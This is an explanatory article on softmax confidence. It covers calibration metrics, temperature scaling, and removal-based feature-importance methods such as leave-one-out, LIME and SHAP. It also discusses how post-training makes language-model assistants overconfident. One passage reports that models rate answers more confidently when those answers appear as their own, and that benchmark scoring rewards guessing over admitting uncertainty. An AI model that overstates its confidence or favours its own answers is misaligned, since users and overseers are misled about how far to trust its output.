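# Softmax confidence as a measure of uncertainty and of feature importance

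## What is softmax confidence, and how does it become a feature-importance score?

Softmax confidence is the probability that a neural-network classifier gives to the class it predicts. A classifier sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes, such as cat, dog or fox for a photograph, or positive or negative for a film review. Most neural classifiers use a formula called the softmax function to output a probability for every class, and people commonly read the largest probability as a measure of the model's certainty. Researchers also use softmax confidence to find out which words or pixels a prediction depends on, by deleting one and measuring how far the confidence falls.

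### From raw scores to probabilities

The last layer of a classifier produces one number per class, called a logit. Logits are raw scores: they can take any value, positive or negative, and they have no natural unit. Softmax turns K logits z_1, …, z_K into K probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

p_k = exp(z_k) / [exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_K)]

Suppose a network given a photograph produces logits of 4 for cat, 2 for dog and 1 for fox. Their exponentials are about 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, which add up to 64.7. Dividing each exponential by this total gives probabilities of 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042, so the network predicts cat with a confidence of 0.84. Because of this division, the probabilities add up to one for any photograph.

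So far, 0.84 is a probability only in the sense that it lies between zero and one. Any stronger claim has to be based on how the network is trained. The usual training objective, cross-entropy (also called negative log-likelihood), assigns each example a loss of −ln p, where p is the probability the network gave to the correct label. If the photograph shows a cat, the loss is −ln 0.844, or 0.17. If it shows a dog, the loss is 2.17, and if it shows a fox, 3.17. Training adjusts the network to lower the average loss, which means moving probability onto correct labels, and confident mistakes produce the largest losses.

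This objective partly justifies the usual reading of softmax outputs as probabilities. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) restates the standard result that the expected loss is lowest exactly when the model's probabilities equal the true distribution of labels for each input. If 70% of the photographs that look just like a given one show cats, then a probability of 0.70 for "cat" gives the lowest expected loss, and 0.60 and 0.99 both give a higher one. However, this result concerns an average over all possible data. A real network trains on a finite set, and once it classifies that set correctly, it can lower the loss further by becoming more confident.

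Software often reports a softmax probability as "confidence" after little processing. Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, audited seven open "typed decision models", language models that write no text and return only probabilities over a list of permitted answers. Developers use such models to route requests, moderate content or screen prompts. The software that ran them also returned a confidence score, which Delaunay found was just the largest probability, p_max, rescaled as (p_max − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K), where K is the number of permitted answers. Probabilities of 0.896, 0.061 and 0.043 gave a confidence of 0.844. A slightly older version of the same software used a formula based on entropy, which gives 0.632 for the same probabilities, but neither score is the probability that the answer is correct.

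### Two questions about one number

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and observed frequency. Of 100 predictions that a calibrated model makes at a confidence of 0.8, about 80 turn out correct. Guo and colleagues write the condition as

P(prediction is correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1.

Calibration alone does not make a predictor useful. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]* (2026) gives the example of a predictor that ignores its input and always returns the overall frequency of each outcome. If half of all reviews are positive, a program that answers "0.5" to every review is perfectly calibrated but cannot distinguish positive reviews from negative ones. Calibration is also defined for a particular population of inputs and labels, so a model that is calibrated on film reviews may not be calibrated on restaurant reviews.

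Researchers usually describe what calibration leaves out by dividing uncertainty into two kinds, aleatoric and epistemic, a distinction that Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) discuss at length in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*. Aleatoric uncertainty lies in the data, because the same input can carry different labels. For example, one critic may write "it passes the time" as praise and another as a complaint. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned. A classifier whose training data contained the word "workmanlike" only twice has little basis for interpreting it in a new review. The practical test in *JUCAL* (2026) is whether more data would reduce the uncertainty. More reviews of the same sort should shrink the epistemic part but not the aleatoric part. Someone who knew the exact distribution of labels for an input would have no epistemic uncertainty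 about it, even if the labels still varied.

The line between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is not very firm. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that an observer who knew a coin's full physical state could predict a toss better than chance, so the same uncertainty is aleatoric in one analysis and epistemic in another. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) proposes a replacement for the two-way view, which it argues contains contradictions. The rough distinction is still enough to explain the problem with softmax confidence, which is that one number has to represent both kinds of uncertainty.

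The problem is clearest for an out-of-distribution input, meaning one unlike those the model trained on. If the cat, dog and fox network is given a chest X-ray, softmax still divides a total of one among the three classes, even though none of the training photographs are relevant.

Whether a model's probabilities are right on average is therefore a separate question from whether a particular input resembles its training data. We can answer the first by collecting many predictions on familiar inputs and comparing confidence with accuracy, but this doesn't answer the second. A network could be very well calibrated on photographs of animals and still label the X-ray a fox with 0.99 confidence. A confidence of 0.5 is just as ambiguous, since it could come from a familiar but blurred photograph or from something the network has no basis to judge. People have long used the same number to answer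 both questions. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) used the largest softmax probability to look for both wrong answers and out-of-distribution inputs, while warning that it is a "misleading confidence proxy when viewed in isolation".

### Deleting a word and watching the number

The simplest way to turn confidence into an explanation is leave-one-out importance: delete one feature, run the model again, and record the fall. In work on language, the usual reference is Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, who erased words, word-vector dimensions and internal units from neural networks and measured the harm. Their own score was the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label. Later papers credit them with a simpler version, which Feng, Wallace and colleagues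 (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, write as

g(x_i) = f(y | x) − f(y | x without x_i)

Here x is the input sentence, x_i is one of its words, y is the class the model predicts for the full sentence, and f(y | x) is the softmax probability of that class. A positive score means that removing the word lowered the model's confidence.

A classifier might label the review "Thin plot but superb acting" as positive with a probability of 0.90. All the numbers in this table are invented.

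| Word deleted | Probability of "positive" afterwards | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| Thin | 0.96 | −0.06 |
| plot | 0.91 | −0.01 |
| but | 0.82 | 0.08 |
| superb | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| acting | 0.88 | 0.02 |

The scores look sensible, since "superb" expresses the verdict and "thin" counts against it. Real results can look just as sensible. When Li and colleagues scored words in film-review sentences, the three highest for their most accurate network were "masterpiece", "sweetest" and "dreadful". Negative scores were also useful because they identified words that misled the network, such as "revelatory" in a negative review that began "flat, but with a revelatory performance". *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) had already applied the approach to images, covering portions of a picture and tracking the classifier's output.

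### Other methods, mostly the same output

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which deletes random groups of words instead of one word at a time. LIME records the class probability for each altered copy, gives more weight to copies closer to the original, and fits a simple linear model to the results. The linear model's coefficients are the importance scores. Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that told posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. They found from the changes in class probability that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject.

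Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built their SHAP method on them. A feature's score is a weighted average of the difference it makes when it joins every possible subset S of the other features:

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S with i) − f(S) ]

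where n is the number of features and f(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are present. Suppose (inventing numbers again) that a review contains two words of praise, and that the probability of "positive" is 0.50 with neither, 0.80 with either one, and 0.90 with both. Leave-one-out gives each word 0.10, because the other word covers for it. The Shapley value averages 0.30 (joining the empty review) and 0.10 (joining the other word), so each gets 0.20, and the two scores add up to the full rise from 0.50 to 0.90. Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods that explain an output as a sum of feature effects, only this rule satisfies three conditions they considered desirable, one of them being that the scores add up in this way. Their practical version, KernelSHAP, fits the same kind of weighted linear model as LIME with a different set of weights.

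Gradient methods estimate the effect of removing a word without deleting it. The gradient measures how fast the output changes as the input changes slightly, and Feng and colleagues multiply it by the word's numerical representation to get the estimate. This takes one forward and one backward run of the network for the whole sentence, whereas leave-one-out needs a separate run for every word. Not every gradient method uses the softmax probability. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) produced early maps of important pixels by taking the gradient of the logit. They had avoided the softmax output when generating images typical of a class, because a class's probability can rise just from other classes' scores falling.

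Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, counted 26 methods that work by removing features. Each method is defined by how it removes a feature, which output it measures, and how it summarises the changes in that output. The softmax probability is a common choice of output, though some methods measure the model's error instead of its prediction. Delaunay's audit, for example, defines leave-one-out, LIME and KernelSHAP on the probability of the predicted class.

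The tests that researchers use to grade explanations rely on the same number. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for explanations of language models, proposed two. Let r be the set of words that an explanation picks out as important:

comprehensiveness = f(y | x) − f(y | x without r)

sufficiency = f(y | x) − f(y | r alone)

Comprehensiveness is the drop in confidence when the chosen words are removed, and a high value is good. Sufficiency is the drop when only the chosen words are kept, and a low value is good. If an explanation of the invented review picks only "superb", its comprehensiveness is 0.49. If "superb" alone gets a probability of 0.87, the explanation's sufficiency is 0.03. For methods that score every word, DeYoung and colleagues average the results over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words.

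On e-SNLI, a dataset where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, LIME reached a comprehensiveness of 0.437, against 0.081 for random scores. Its sufficiency was 0.389, against 0.487. LIME found words that change the probability, but it is designed to find such words, and the test measures the same effect. If the probability is a poor guide to the evidence, both the explanation and its score can be wrong. DeYoung and colleagues said that how to measure faithfulness, meaning whether the chosen words influenced the prediction, was an open question.

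### The premise

Using softmax confidence to score feature importance relies on the reasonable premise that a fall in confidence measures the evidence removed. Covert and colleagues trace this premise to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, in which an investigator removes one circumstance and attributes the change in outcome to it.

In an ideal case, the fall in confidence when a word is removed does reflect what the word contributed. Suppose the model's probabilities equal the true ones, and removing "superb" leaves the model with exactly what a reader would know from "Thin plot but ___ acting". The right probability for the gapped sentence is then an average over all the words that might fill the gap, weighted by how likely each one is there. Covert and colleagues argue that this kind of averaging is the only form of removal consistent with the rules of probability, and they show that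 it lets removal-based scores be interpreted in terms of information.

In practice, this method can fall short of the ideal in two ways. First, the confidence may be unreliable. An important word gets a score near zero if the probability stays at 0.95 after the word is removed, and an unimportant word gets a high score if removing it changes the probability sharply. In *Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors*, Wallace, Feng and Boyd-Graber (2018) attribute much of the difficulty in judging which words are important to this problem.

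The other is a bad removal. Most models need a complete input, so "removing" a feature means giving the model a different input, such as a sentence with the word deleted or replaced by a mask symbol, or a photograph with a patch blanked out. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) argue in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* that such inputs are generally out-of-distribution for the model. Few critics write sentences like "Thin plot but acting", for example. Some of the 0.49 credited to "superb" could therefore come from the network's response to broken English rather than from the loss of a word of praise, and the subtraction doesn't separate the two.

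## Why do networks' confidence scores fail to match their accuracy?

A neural network's confidence often fails to match its accuracy because training can keep raising confidence after the network has stopped making mistakes on its training examples. Much of the early work on this problem was on overconfident image classifiers, whose average confidence was higher than their accuracy. Newer image classifiers follow no single pattern, and some are underconfident. Language models tend to be well calibrated after their initial training on text but overconfident after the further training that turns them into assistants.

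### Measuring the mismatch

The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, researchers sort predictions into bins by confidence and find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin. The ECE is the average of these gaps, with fuller bins counting for more:

ECE = Σ_m (|B_m| / n) × |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|

Here n is the number of predictions, |B_m| is the number in bin m, and acc and conf are the accuracy and average confidence in that bin. Suppose the network that tells cats, dogs and foxes apart labels 200 photographs, and its confidence never drops below 0.4. With three bins, the results (invented here) might look like this:

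| Confidence | Photographs | Average confidence | Number correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 40 | 0.52 | 22 | 0.55 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 60 | 0.71 | 39 | 0.65 | 0.06 |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 100 | 0.95 | 83 | 0.83 | 0.12 |

The bins hold 20%, 30% and 50% of the photographs, so the ECE is 0.2 × 0.03 + 0.3 × 0.06 + 0.5 × 0.12 = 0.084, or 8.4%. The network is slightly underconfident in the lowest bin and overconfident in the other two, but the ECE does not record the direction of a gap.

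The ECE also depends on the size of the bins. If all 200 photographs go into one bin, the average confidence is 0.792 and the accuracy is 0.72, so the ECE falls to 7.2%, because underconfidence on the 40 hardest photographs cancels some of the overconfidence on the rest. Very small bins inflate the ECE. A perfectly calibrated network with a confidence of 0.7 should label 7 photographs in 10 correctly, but by chance it will often get 6 or 8. Chance alone produces an average gap between confidence and accuracy of about 0.11 in bins of 10 photographs and about 0.01 in bins of 1,000.

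Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) showed in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that the number of bins can reverse a study's conclusion. Gaps between confidence and accuracy that arise by chance tend to be smaller for more accurate models, so adding bins makes less accurate models look worse. In one group of image networks, the more accurate ones had higher or lower ECE than the others depending only on the number of bins. Studies also divide predictions into bins differently. Guo and colleagues used 15 bins that each covered an equal range of confidence, while Minderer and colleagues used 100 bins that each held an equal number of predictions, so their ECE figures are not directly comparable.

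Even an ECE of zero is little guide to whether a single prediction is right. Suppose that 95 of the 100 photographs in the top bin had been correct. The gap would be zero, but the network would have given five wrong labels with the same confidence as the 95 right ones. *Uncertainty-Aware Post-Hoc Calibration* (Gharoun, Khorshidi and colleagues, 2025) argues that averaging within bins can hide such confidently wrong predictions. This matters for feature importance because a leave-one-out score compares the network's confidence on a single sentence before and after a deletion, without averaging over many sentences.

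An uninformative predictor, such as one that answers "0.5" to every review, can have an ECE of zero. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) therefore also reports the Brier score, the average squared difference between the model's probabilities and the outcome, which counts as 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. In expectation, this score is lowest when the model gives the true probabilities, so an uninformative model cannot get the best score.

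### The 2017 finding

In 2005, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana reported that neural networks typically gave well-calibrated probabilities on two-class tasks. Guo and colleagues found in 2017 that this was no longer true. The networks they tested on six sets of images and several collections of documents typically had an expected calibration error (ECE) between 4% and 10%. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the average confidence of LeNet, a five-layer design from 1998, was close to its accuracy. A 110-layer ResNet was more accurate, but its confidence was far higher than its accuracy.

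Guo and colleagues corrected most of the error with temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one number, T, before applying softmax:

p_k = exp(z_k / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

With T = 2, the earlier logits of 4, 2 and 1 become 2, 1 and 0.5, and the confidence in "cat" falls from 0.84 to 0.63. A T below one raises confidence. Changing T does not change the order of the classes, so accuracy stays the same. Researchers choose the T that gives the lowest cross-entropy loss on examples that the network did not train on.

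These are some of the results:

| Dataset | Network | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet, 110 layers | 16.53% | 1.26% |
| CIFAR-100 | LeNet, 5 layers | 4.85% | 2.02% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs, 10 classes) | ResNet, 110 layers | 4.60% | 0.83% |
| ImageNet (photographs, 1,000 classes) | ResNet, 152 layers | 5.48% | 1.86% |
| Birds (photographs, 200 species) | ResNet, 50 layers | 9.19% | 1.85% |
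| 20 News (articles, 20 topics) | Deep averaging network | 8.02% | 4.11% |
| Film reviews, positive or negative | TreeLSTM | 6.63% | 1.84% |
| Reuters (articles, 8 topics) | Deep averaging network | 0.85% | 0.91% |

Temperature scaling improved every network except the Reuters one, which already had an ECE below 1%. More flexible corrections did no better on the images. Vector scaling, which fits a separate multiplier for each class, learned nearly the same multiplier for every class. Matrix scaling, which also lets each class's logit affect the others, raised the ECE of the 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 to 25.49%, because it has so many parameters that it overfits a small held-out set. Temperature scaling divides all the logits by a single number, so its success suggests that these networks shared roughly one fault, which was that all their logits were too large.

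Guo and colleagues also varied the design of the networks to see what made calibration worse. On CIFAR-100, ECE grew substantially when they added layers to a ResNet and when they made its layers wider, even though both changes can reduce classification error. Batch normalisation, which stabilises training by standardising the signals inside a network, made a six-layer network slightly more accurate but worse calibrated. A 110-layer ResNet became better calibrated as they increased weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and its calibration kept improving well past the point where accuracy was highest. Guo and colleagues offered an explanation that fits most of these results, but they did not claim to have shown that any of these factors caused miscalibration.

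### How confidence outgrows accuracy

Networks are trained to minimize the cross-entropy loss, −ln p, where p is the probability they assign to the correct label. Early in training, a network lowers this loss mainly by learning to classify more examples correctly. A large network eventually classifies nearly all of its training examples correctly, but the loss is still above zero because p is still below one. The easiest way to reduce the loss further is to make the logits larger.

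Suppose ten training photographs all show cats, and the network gives each of them logits of 4, 2 and 1 for cat, dog and fox. It also gives these logits to ten new photographs, but two of those show dogs. This table shows what happens if the network doubles or triples its logits:

| Logits | Confidence in "cat" | Training loss | Loss on new photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 2, 1 | 0.844 | 0.17 | 0.57 |
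| 8, 4, 2 | 0.980 | 0.02 | 0.82 |
| 12, 6, 3 | 0.997 | 0.003 | 1.20 |

The predictions are the same in every row, so accuracy stays at 100% on the training photographs and 80% on the new ones. Training loss falls towards zero, while the loss on new photographs doubles because the two mistakes add more and more to it. Training minimizes only the training loss. The gradient of that loss with respect to the correct class's logit is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability assigned to that class. It shrinks as p approaches one but never reaches zero, so the logits can keep growing for as long as training continues, unless something such as weight decay limits them.

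Guo and colleagues observed this pattern in a 110-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-100. When they reduced the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) halfway through training, the test error and test loss both dropped immediately. For the rest of training, the test error kept falling, from 29% to 27%, but the test loss rose because the network's probabilities were getting worse.

The explanation also fits the effects of depth, width and weight decay. Deeper and wider networks can fit all their training examples more easily, so they sooner reach the stage where training only makes the logits larger. Weight decay discourages large logits. Batch normalisation is harder to explain, and Guo and colleagues said they could not pinpoint how it affects a network's final predictions.

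More recent experiments support this account for networks trained from scratch with cross-entropy. In *Socrates Loss*, Gómez-Gálvez, Olenyi and colleagues (2026) tracked accuracy and ECE throughout training on four image datasets. With cross-entropy, ECE generally rose during training, and in the two exceptions it fell only slightly. They also attribute the poor calibration to easy examples, which continue to enlarge the logits after the network already classifies them with high confidence.

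### Newer image networks

Minderer and colleagues tested 180 image models from 16 families and found that more accurate networks were not generally worse calibrated, although the 2017 results had seemed to imply they would be. Several recent families were both accurate and well calibrated on ImageNet. The best were the Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer, which do not use convolutions, the small filters that a ResNet slides across an image. They remained better calibrated than older networks even after temperature scaling was applied to all the models.

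Within most families, the larger models still had slightly higher ECE, as Guo and colleagues had found, but they were also more accurate. The amount of training data did not explain the differences between families. Minderer and colleagues compared versions of BiT, a family of large ResNets, pretrained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million or 300 million images. For one BiT model, the ECE after temperature scaling was 1.85%, 1.82% and 1.85% at the three dataset sizes. They concluded that architecture is probably a major factor in calibration, and speculated that the absence of convolutions might be the important difference.

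Architecture alone doesn't guarantee good calibration, however, and a Vision Transformer can be badly overconfident when it has little data. When Gómez-Gálvez and colleagues trained one from scratch on CIFAR-100 with cross-entropy, its ECE was 16.42%. When they instead fine-tuned one that had been pretrained on millions of images, the ECE was 1.49%. The comparison is rough, since CIFAR-100 is too small to train this architecture well and the accuracy of the fine-tuned models varied widely between runs.

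The choice of loss function also affects how well confidence matches accuracy. Focal loss multiplies the cross-entropy of each example by (1 − p)^γ, where the developer chooses γ. With γ = 2, an example whose correct class already has p = 0.9 counts for only 1% of its usual loss, so enlarging its logits reduces the loss much less. Socrates Loss, which Gómez-Gálvez and colleagues propose, combines this idea with an extra "unknown" class. It penalizes the network during training for giving a wrong class more probability than "unknown". On CIFAR-100, a 110-layer ResNet had an ECE of 10.17% with cross-entropy, 6.49% with focal loss and 2.86% with Socrates Loss. The network was underconfident with focal loss. Some fine-tuned Vision Transformers were also underconfident, including those trained with Socrates Loss.

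These results show that temperature scaling is less dependable than it seemed in 2017. It still helped most of the networks trained with cross-entropy, such as the ResNet, whose ECE fell from 10.17% to 2.90%. But it raised ECE for networks trained with Socrates Loss in all seven combinations of dataset and architecture, for instance from 2.86% to 7.19% on the same ResNet. It also raised the ECE of the Vision Transformer fine-tuned with cross-entropy, from 1.49% to 7.60%.

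Gómez-Gálvez and colleagues attribute the failures to the method being designed to correct overconfidence. This can't be the full explanation, because a T below one would correct a network that is underconfident throughout. But a single T can't correct a network that is overconfident on some predictions and underconfident on others, because it moves every confidence in the same direction. Guo and colleagues had found vector scaling no better than a single temperature, but it reduced the ECE of the Socrates Loss networks in five of the seven cases.

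### When the inputs change

Ovadia and colleagues trained ResNets on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, then measured their accuracy and calibration on distorted images from the same datasets. They used 16 types of distortion, such as blur, at five levels of intensity. Both accuracy and calibration got worse as the distortion increased. Temperature scaling gave a low ECE on clean and lightly distorted images, but the ECE rose significantly on heavily distorted ones.

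Temperature scaling fails on blurred images because researchers choose the temperature, T, using clean images and then leave it fixed. If T is exactly right for clean photographs, the network correctly classifies 84% of those to which it assigns a confidence of 0.84. If it gives the same logits to a group of blurred photographs but classifies only 60% of them correctly, its confidence is still 0.84. The clean photographs gave researchers no information about how much accuracy would fall.

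Averaging the predictions of ten separately trained networks worked better, giving the lowest ECE under strong distortion. Five networks were enough for most of the benefit. Single networks with twice as many filters were no better calibrated than ordinary ones under medium or strong distortion, so size alone does not explain the ensembles' advantage. *Soft Calibration Objectives for Neural Networks* (Karandikar, Cain and colleagues, 2021) improved temperature scaling by choosing T to minimise a smoothed version of ECE instead of cross-entropy. This reduced calibration error on distorted images more than the standard method did, but the error still grew with the distortion.

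In tests by Minderer and colleagues, the calibration of two newer architectures, Vision Transformers and MLP-Mixers, declined more slowly under distortion than that of other families. Larger models were better calibrated than smaller ones on heavily distorted images, the reverse of the trend on clean images. The families with the best calibration on ordinary ImageNet photographs tended to keep their lead on other collections, including one of drawings and sculptures. Good calibration on familiar images can therefore help in choosing between architectures, even though a temperature that works on those images may fail on others.

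Recalibrating these newer models still has the weakness that Ovadia and colleagues found. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) reports that recalibration clearly helped current image models on clean and mildly corrupted images but could make their calibration worse on severely corrupted ones. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found a similar limit in models that classify satellite images. In one test with moderately heavy cloud, temperature scaling left the ECE almost unchanged, at 40.3% compared with 40.0% before. Replacing the final layer with one that estimates its own uncertainty roughly halved the overconfidence under heavy cloud.

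Leave-one-out importance depends on incomplete sentences, which are also a change of input, so a network that is well calibrated on complete sentences may not be on incomplete ones.

### Why language models start out well calibrated

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary and applies softmax, so it is a classifier with a very large number of classes. On a multiple-choice question, the probabilities of the tokens A, B, C and D serve as its confidence in each answer.

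A base model has only been through pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. Pretraining uses cross-entropy, the same loss that makes many image classifiers overconfident, yet base models are often well calibrated. One reason is that miscalibration leaves room to lower the loss. Suppose a model gives its top answer a probability of 0.7 on a set of yes-or-no questions, but is right only 60% of the time. Its average loss is 0.696. If it lowered the probability to 0.6 on all of them, the loss would fall to 0.673. If no easy change can lower a model's loss any further, the model should not be miscalibrated in this way.

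*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this. A model is perfectly calibrated on a set of data if and only if no adjustment that depends only on its confidence would lower its loss on that data. The paper assumes that pretraining finds all such adjustments, and gives only partial proofs that it does.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give a short derivation of a similar result. Take all the texts to which the model gives a probability above some threshold. Let b be the total probability that the model gives them, and let a be how often they occur in the training distribution. Now multiply the model's probability for each of these texts by a factor s, and rescale all the probabilities so that they still add up to one. The average loss changes by

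ln(1 − b + sb) − a ln s

The slope of this expression at s = 1 is b − a. If the model gives these texts too much probability, b is larger than a, and a slightly smaller s lowers the loss. If it gives them too little, a slightly larger s lowers the loss. When a = b, changing s cannot lower the loss. This result covers a single threshold, so it is weaker than a guarantee of low ECE.

Both arguments require the loss to be close to its minimum on new data as well as on the training data. The ResNet that Guo and colleagues trained on CIFAR-100 failed this condition because its loss on test images was rising. A language model's loss on new text is probably less likely to rise like this during pretraining. The same words can have many continuations, so a model cannot predict every next token with certainty, and enlarging all its logits would soon raise its training loss too.

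### One answer in several wordings

Token probabilities are harder to interpret when the model answers in its own words. Asked for the capital of France, a model might write "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". If these have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, and "Lyon" has the remaining 0.1, the model gives Paris a total probability of 0.9, but no single wording has more than 0.4. A sentence can therefore have a low probability because the model is uncertain of the answer, or only because the answer can be phrased in many ways.

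Nakkiran and colleagues dealt with this by grouping answers by meaning. They sampled 50 responses to each question, usually had another language model reduce each response to a short answer, and used the most common answer's share of the responses as the confidence. They ran more than 650 experiments on trivia, factual questions and mathematics, with models of 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Nearly all the base models, including the smallest, were well calibrated when they answered in a single word or a sentence.

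The same base models were no longer well calibrated on mathematics when they wrote out their reasoning first. On school-level problems, the most common answer was nearly always correct but often made up only a modest share of the 50 responses, so the models were underconfident.

Nakkiran and colleagues had predicted this from their theory. To lower its confidence in the answer "Paris", a model has to adjust the probability of the first token, however the answer is worded. It can do so only if it can predict the distribution of its final answers from the question alone. This is easy for the capital of France but difficult for a problem that takes several steps. To test the idea, they trained a small add-on to predict each model's distribution of answers from the question. The models for which this worked well also tended to be better calibrated.

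### What post-training does

Post-training turns a base model into an assistant. It often begins with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on example answers with a cross-entropy loss. Developers then train the model to favour answers that people prefer or that a grader marks as correct, using methods such as reinforcement learning and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers.

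Rewarding correct answers does not encourage accurate probabilities. Suppose that for a type of question, answer A is right 70% of the time and answer B is right the other 30%. If a model chooses A with probability q and B otherwise, and earns one point for each correct answer, its average reward is 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q), or 0.3 + 0.4q. This is highest when q = 1, so training moves q towards 1, whereas minimizing cross-entropy would move it towards 0.7.

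Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B to separate the effects of supervised fine-tuning and DPO. The base version and the one trained only with supervised fine-tuning were fairly well calibrated, but the version also trained with DPO was significantly miscalibrated. Many of the other post-trained models they tested were miscalibrated too, usually because they were overconfident. In 2023, OpenAI had similarly reported that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

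More recent models show the same pattern. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested six open models available in both base and post-trained versions. It used MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, and measured each model's confidence from the probabilities of the answer letters.

| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, post-trained | ECE, base | ECE, post-trained |
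|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 69.1% | 6.6% | 16.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 79.3% | 5.7% | 10.9% |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 73.0% | 4.3% | 24.2% |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 83.2% | 4.0% | 13.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 58.1% | 6.2% | 42.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.5% | 10.3% | 24.5% |

After post-training, every model was more accurate but worse calibrated, with expected calibration error (ECE) rising by 15.8 percentage points on average. The smaller post-trained model in each family had a higher ECE than the larger one, so a developer who chooses a small assistant model to save money may also get less reliable confidence scores.

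The post-trained models in the table used their usual chat format, which labels each piece of text as the user's or the assistant's. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also ran them without it. Post-training alone raised ECE by about 13 points, and the chat format added nearly 3 more.

They then tested whether a model's confidence in an answer depends on who appears to have given it. They showed each model a question with an answer, asked whether the answer was correct, and recorded the probability of the token for "true". The probability was 15.8 points higher on average when the answer appeared as the model's own than when the same answer appeared as the user's. The evidence for the answer was identical in both cases, so the difference came entirely from how the conversation was laid out.

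The way developers evaluate models also encourages overconfidence. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined mark each answer as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". Under this rule, guessing always has an expected score at least as high as admitting uncertainty. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues that training will continue to damage calibration as long as developers optimise for accuracy without also measuring calibration.

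Post-training may also make a model's answers depend more on a question's wording. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2, a 2023 model family. The base model was well calibrated on individual paraphrases of a question, while the chat model's answers varied more across paraphrases. When deleting a word lowers a chat model's confidence, some of the drop could therefore reflect sensitivity to phrasing, even if the word contributed little to the meaning.

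## Does softmax confidence fall when a network meets something it does not know?

Softmax confidence usually falls when a network receives an input unlike its training data, but often not by much. Some inputs that resemble nothing in the training data get a confidence of almost 1. Still, confidence separates most familiar images from most unfamiliar ones in standard tests. It therefore carries some information about epistemic uncertainty, the kind that comes from what a model has not learned, although critics have concluded that it carries none.

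### Why calibration does not answer the question

A program that answers "0.5" to every film review can be perfectly calibrated, but it lacks sharpness, the amount of information that predictions carry about individual inputs. According to *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026), calibration and sharpness are in tension because more informative predictions are harder to keep calibrated.

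A probability of 0.5 can also describe either a fair coin or complete ignorance. Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025), in *Calibrated and uncertain?*, make the difference exact with a standard result from Bayesian statistics. Suppose we want to know how often a certain kind of review is positive, and we start by treating every frequency from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After we have seen N such reviews, S of them positive, our estimate and its variance are

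estimate = (S + 1) / (N + 2)

variance = estimate × (1 − estimate) / (N + 3)

| Reviews seen | Positive | Estimate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 0.50 | 0.016 |

The estimate is the same in every row, but it is based on no reviews in the first row and a thousand in the last. A softmax output corresponds only to the third column.

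The formula also shows why caution and calibration are separate goals. After a single positive review, the estimate is 0.67, but the observed frequency is 1. Pulling the estimate towards 0.5 introduces a bias, which Grefsrud and colleagues consider desirable where data are scarce. They also tested six methods of estimating uncertainty on artificial two-class data whose true probabilities they knew. All six were well calibrated, but none of the four that used neural networks, which included an ensemble and dropout sampling, gave uncertainty estimates that consistently reflected the lack of data far from the training examples.

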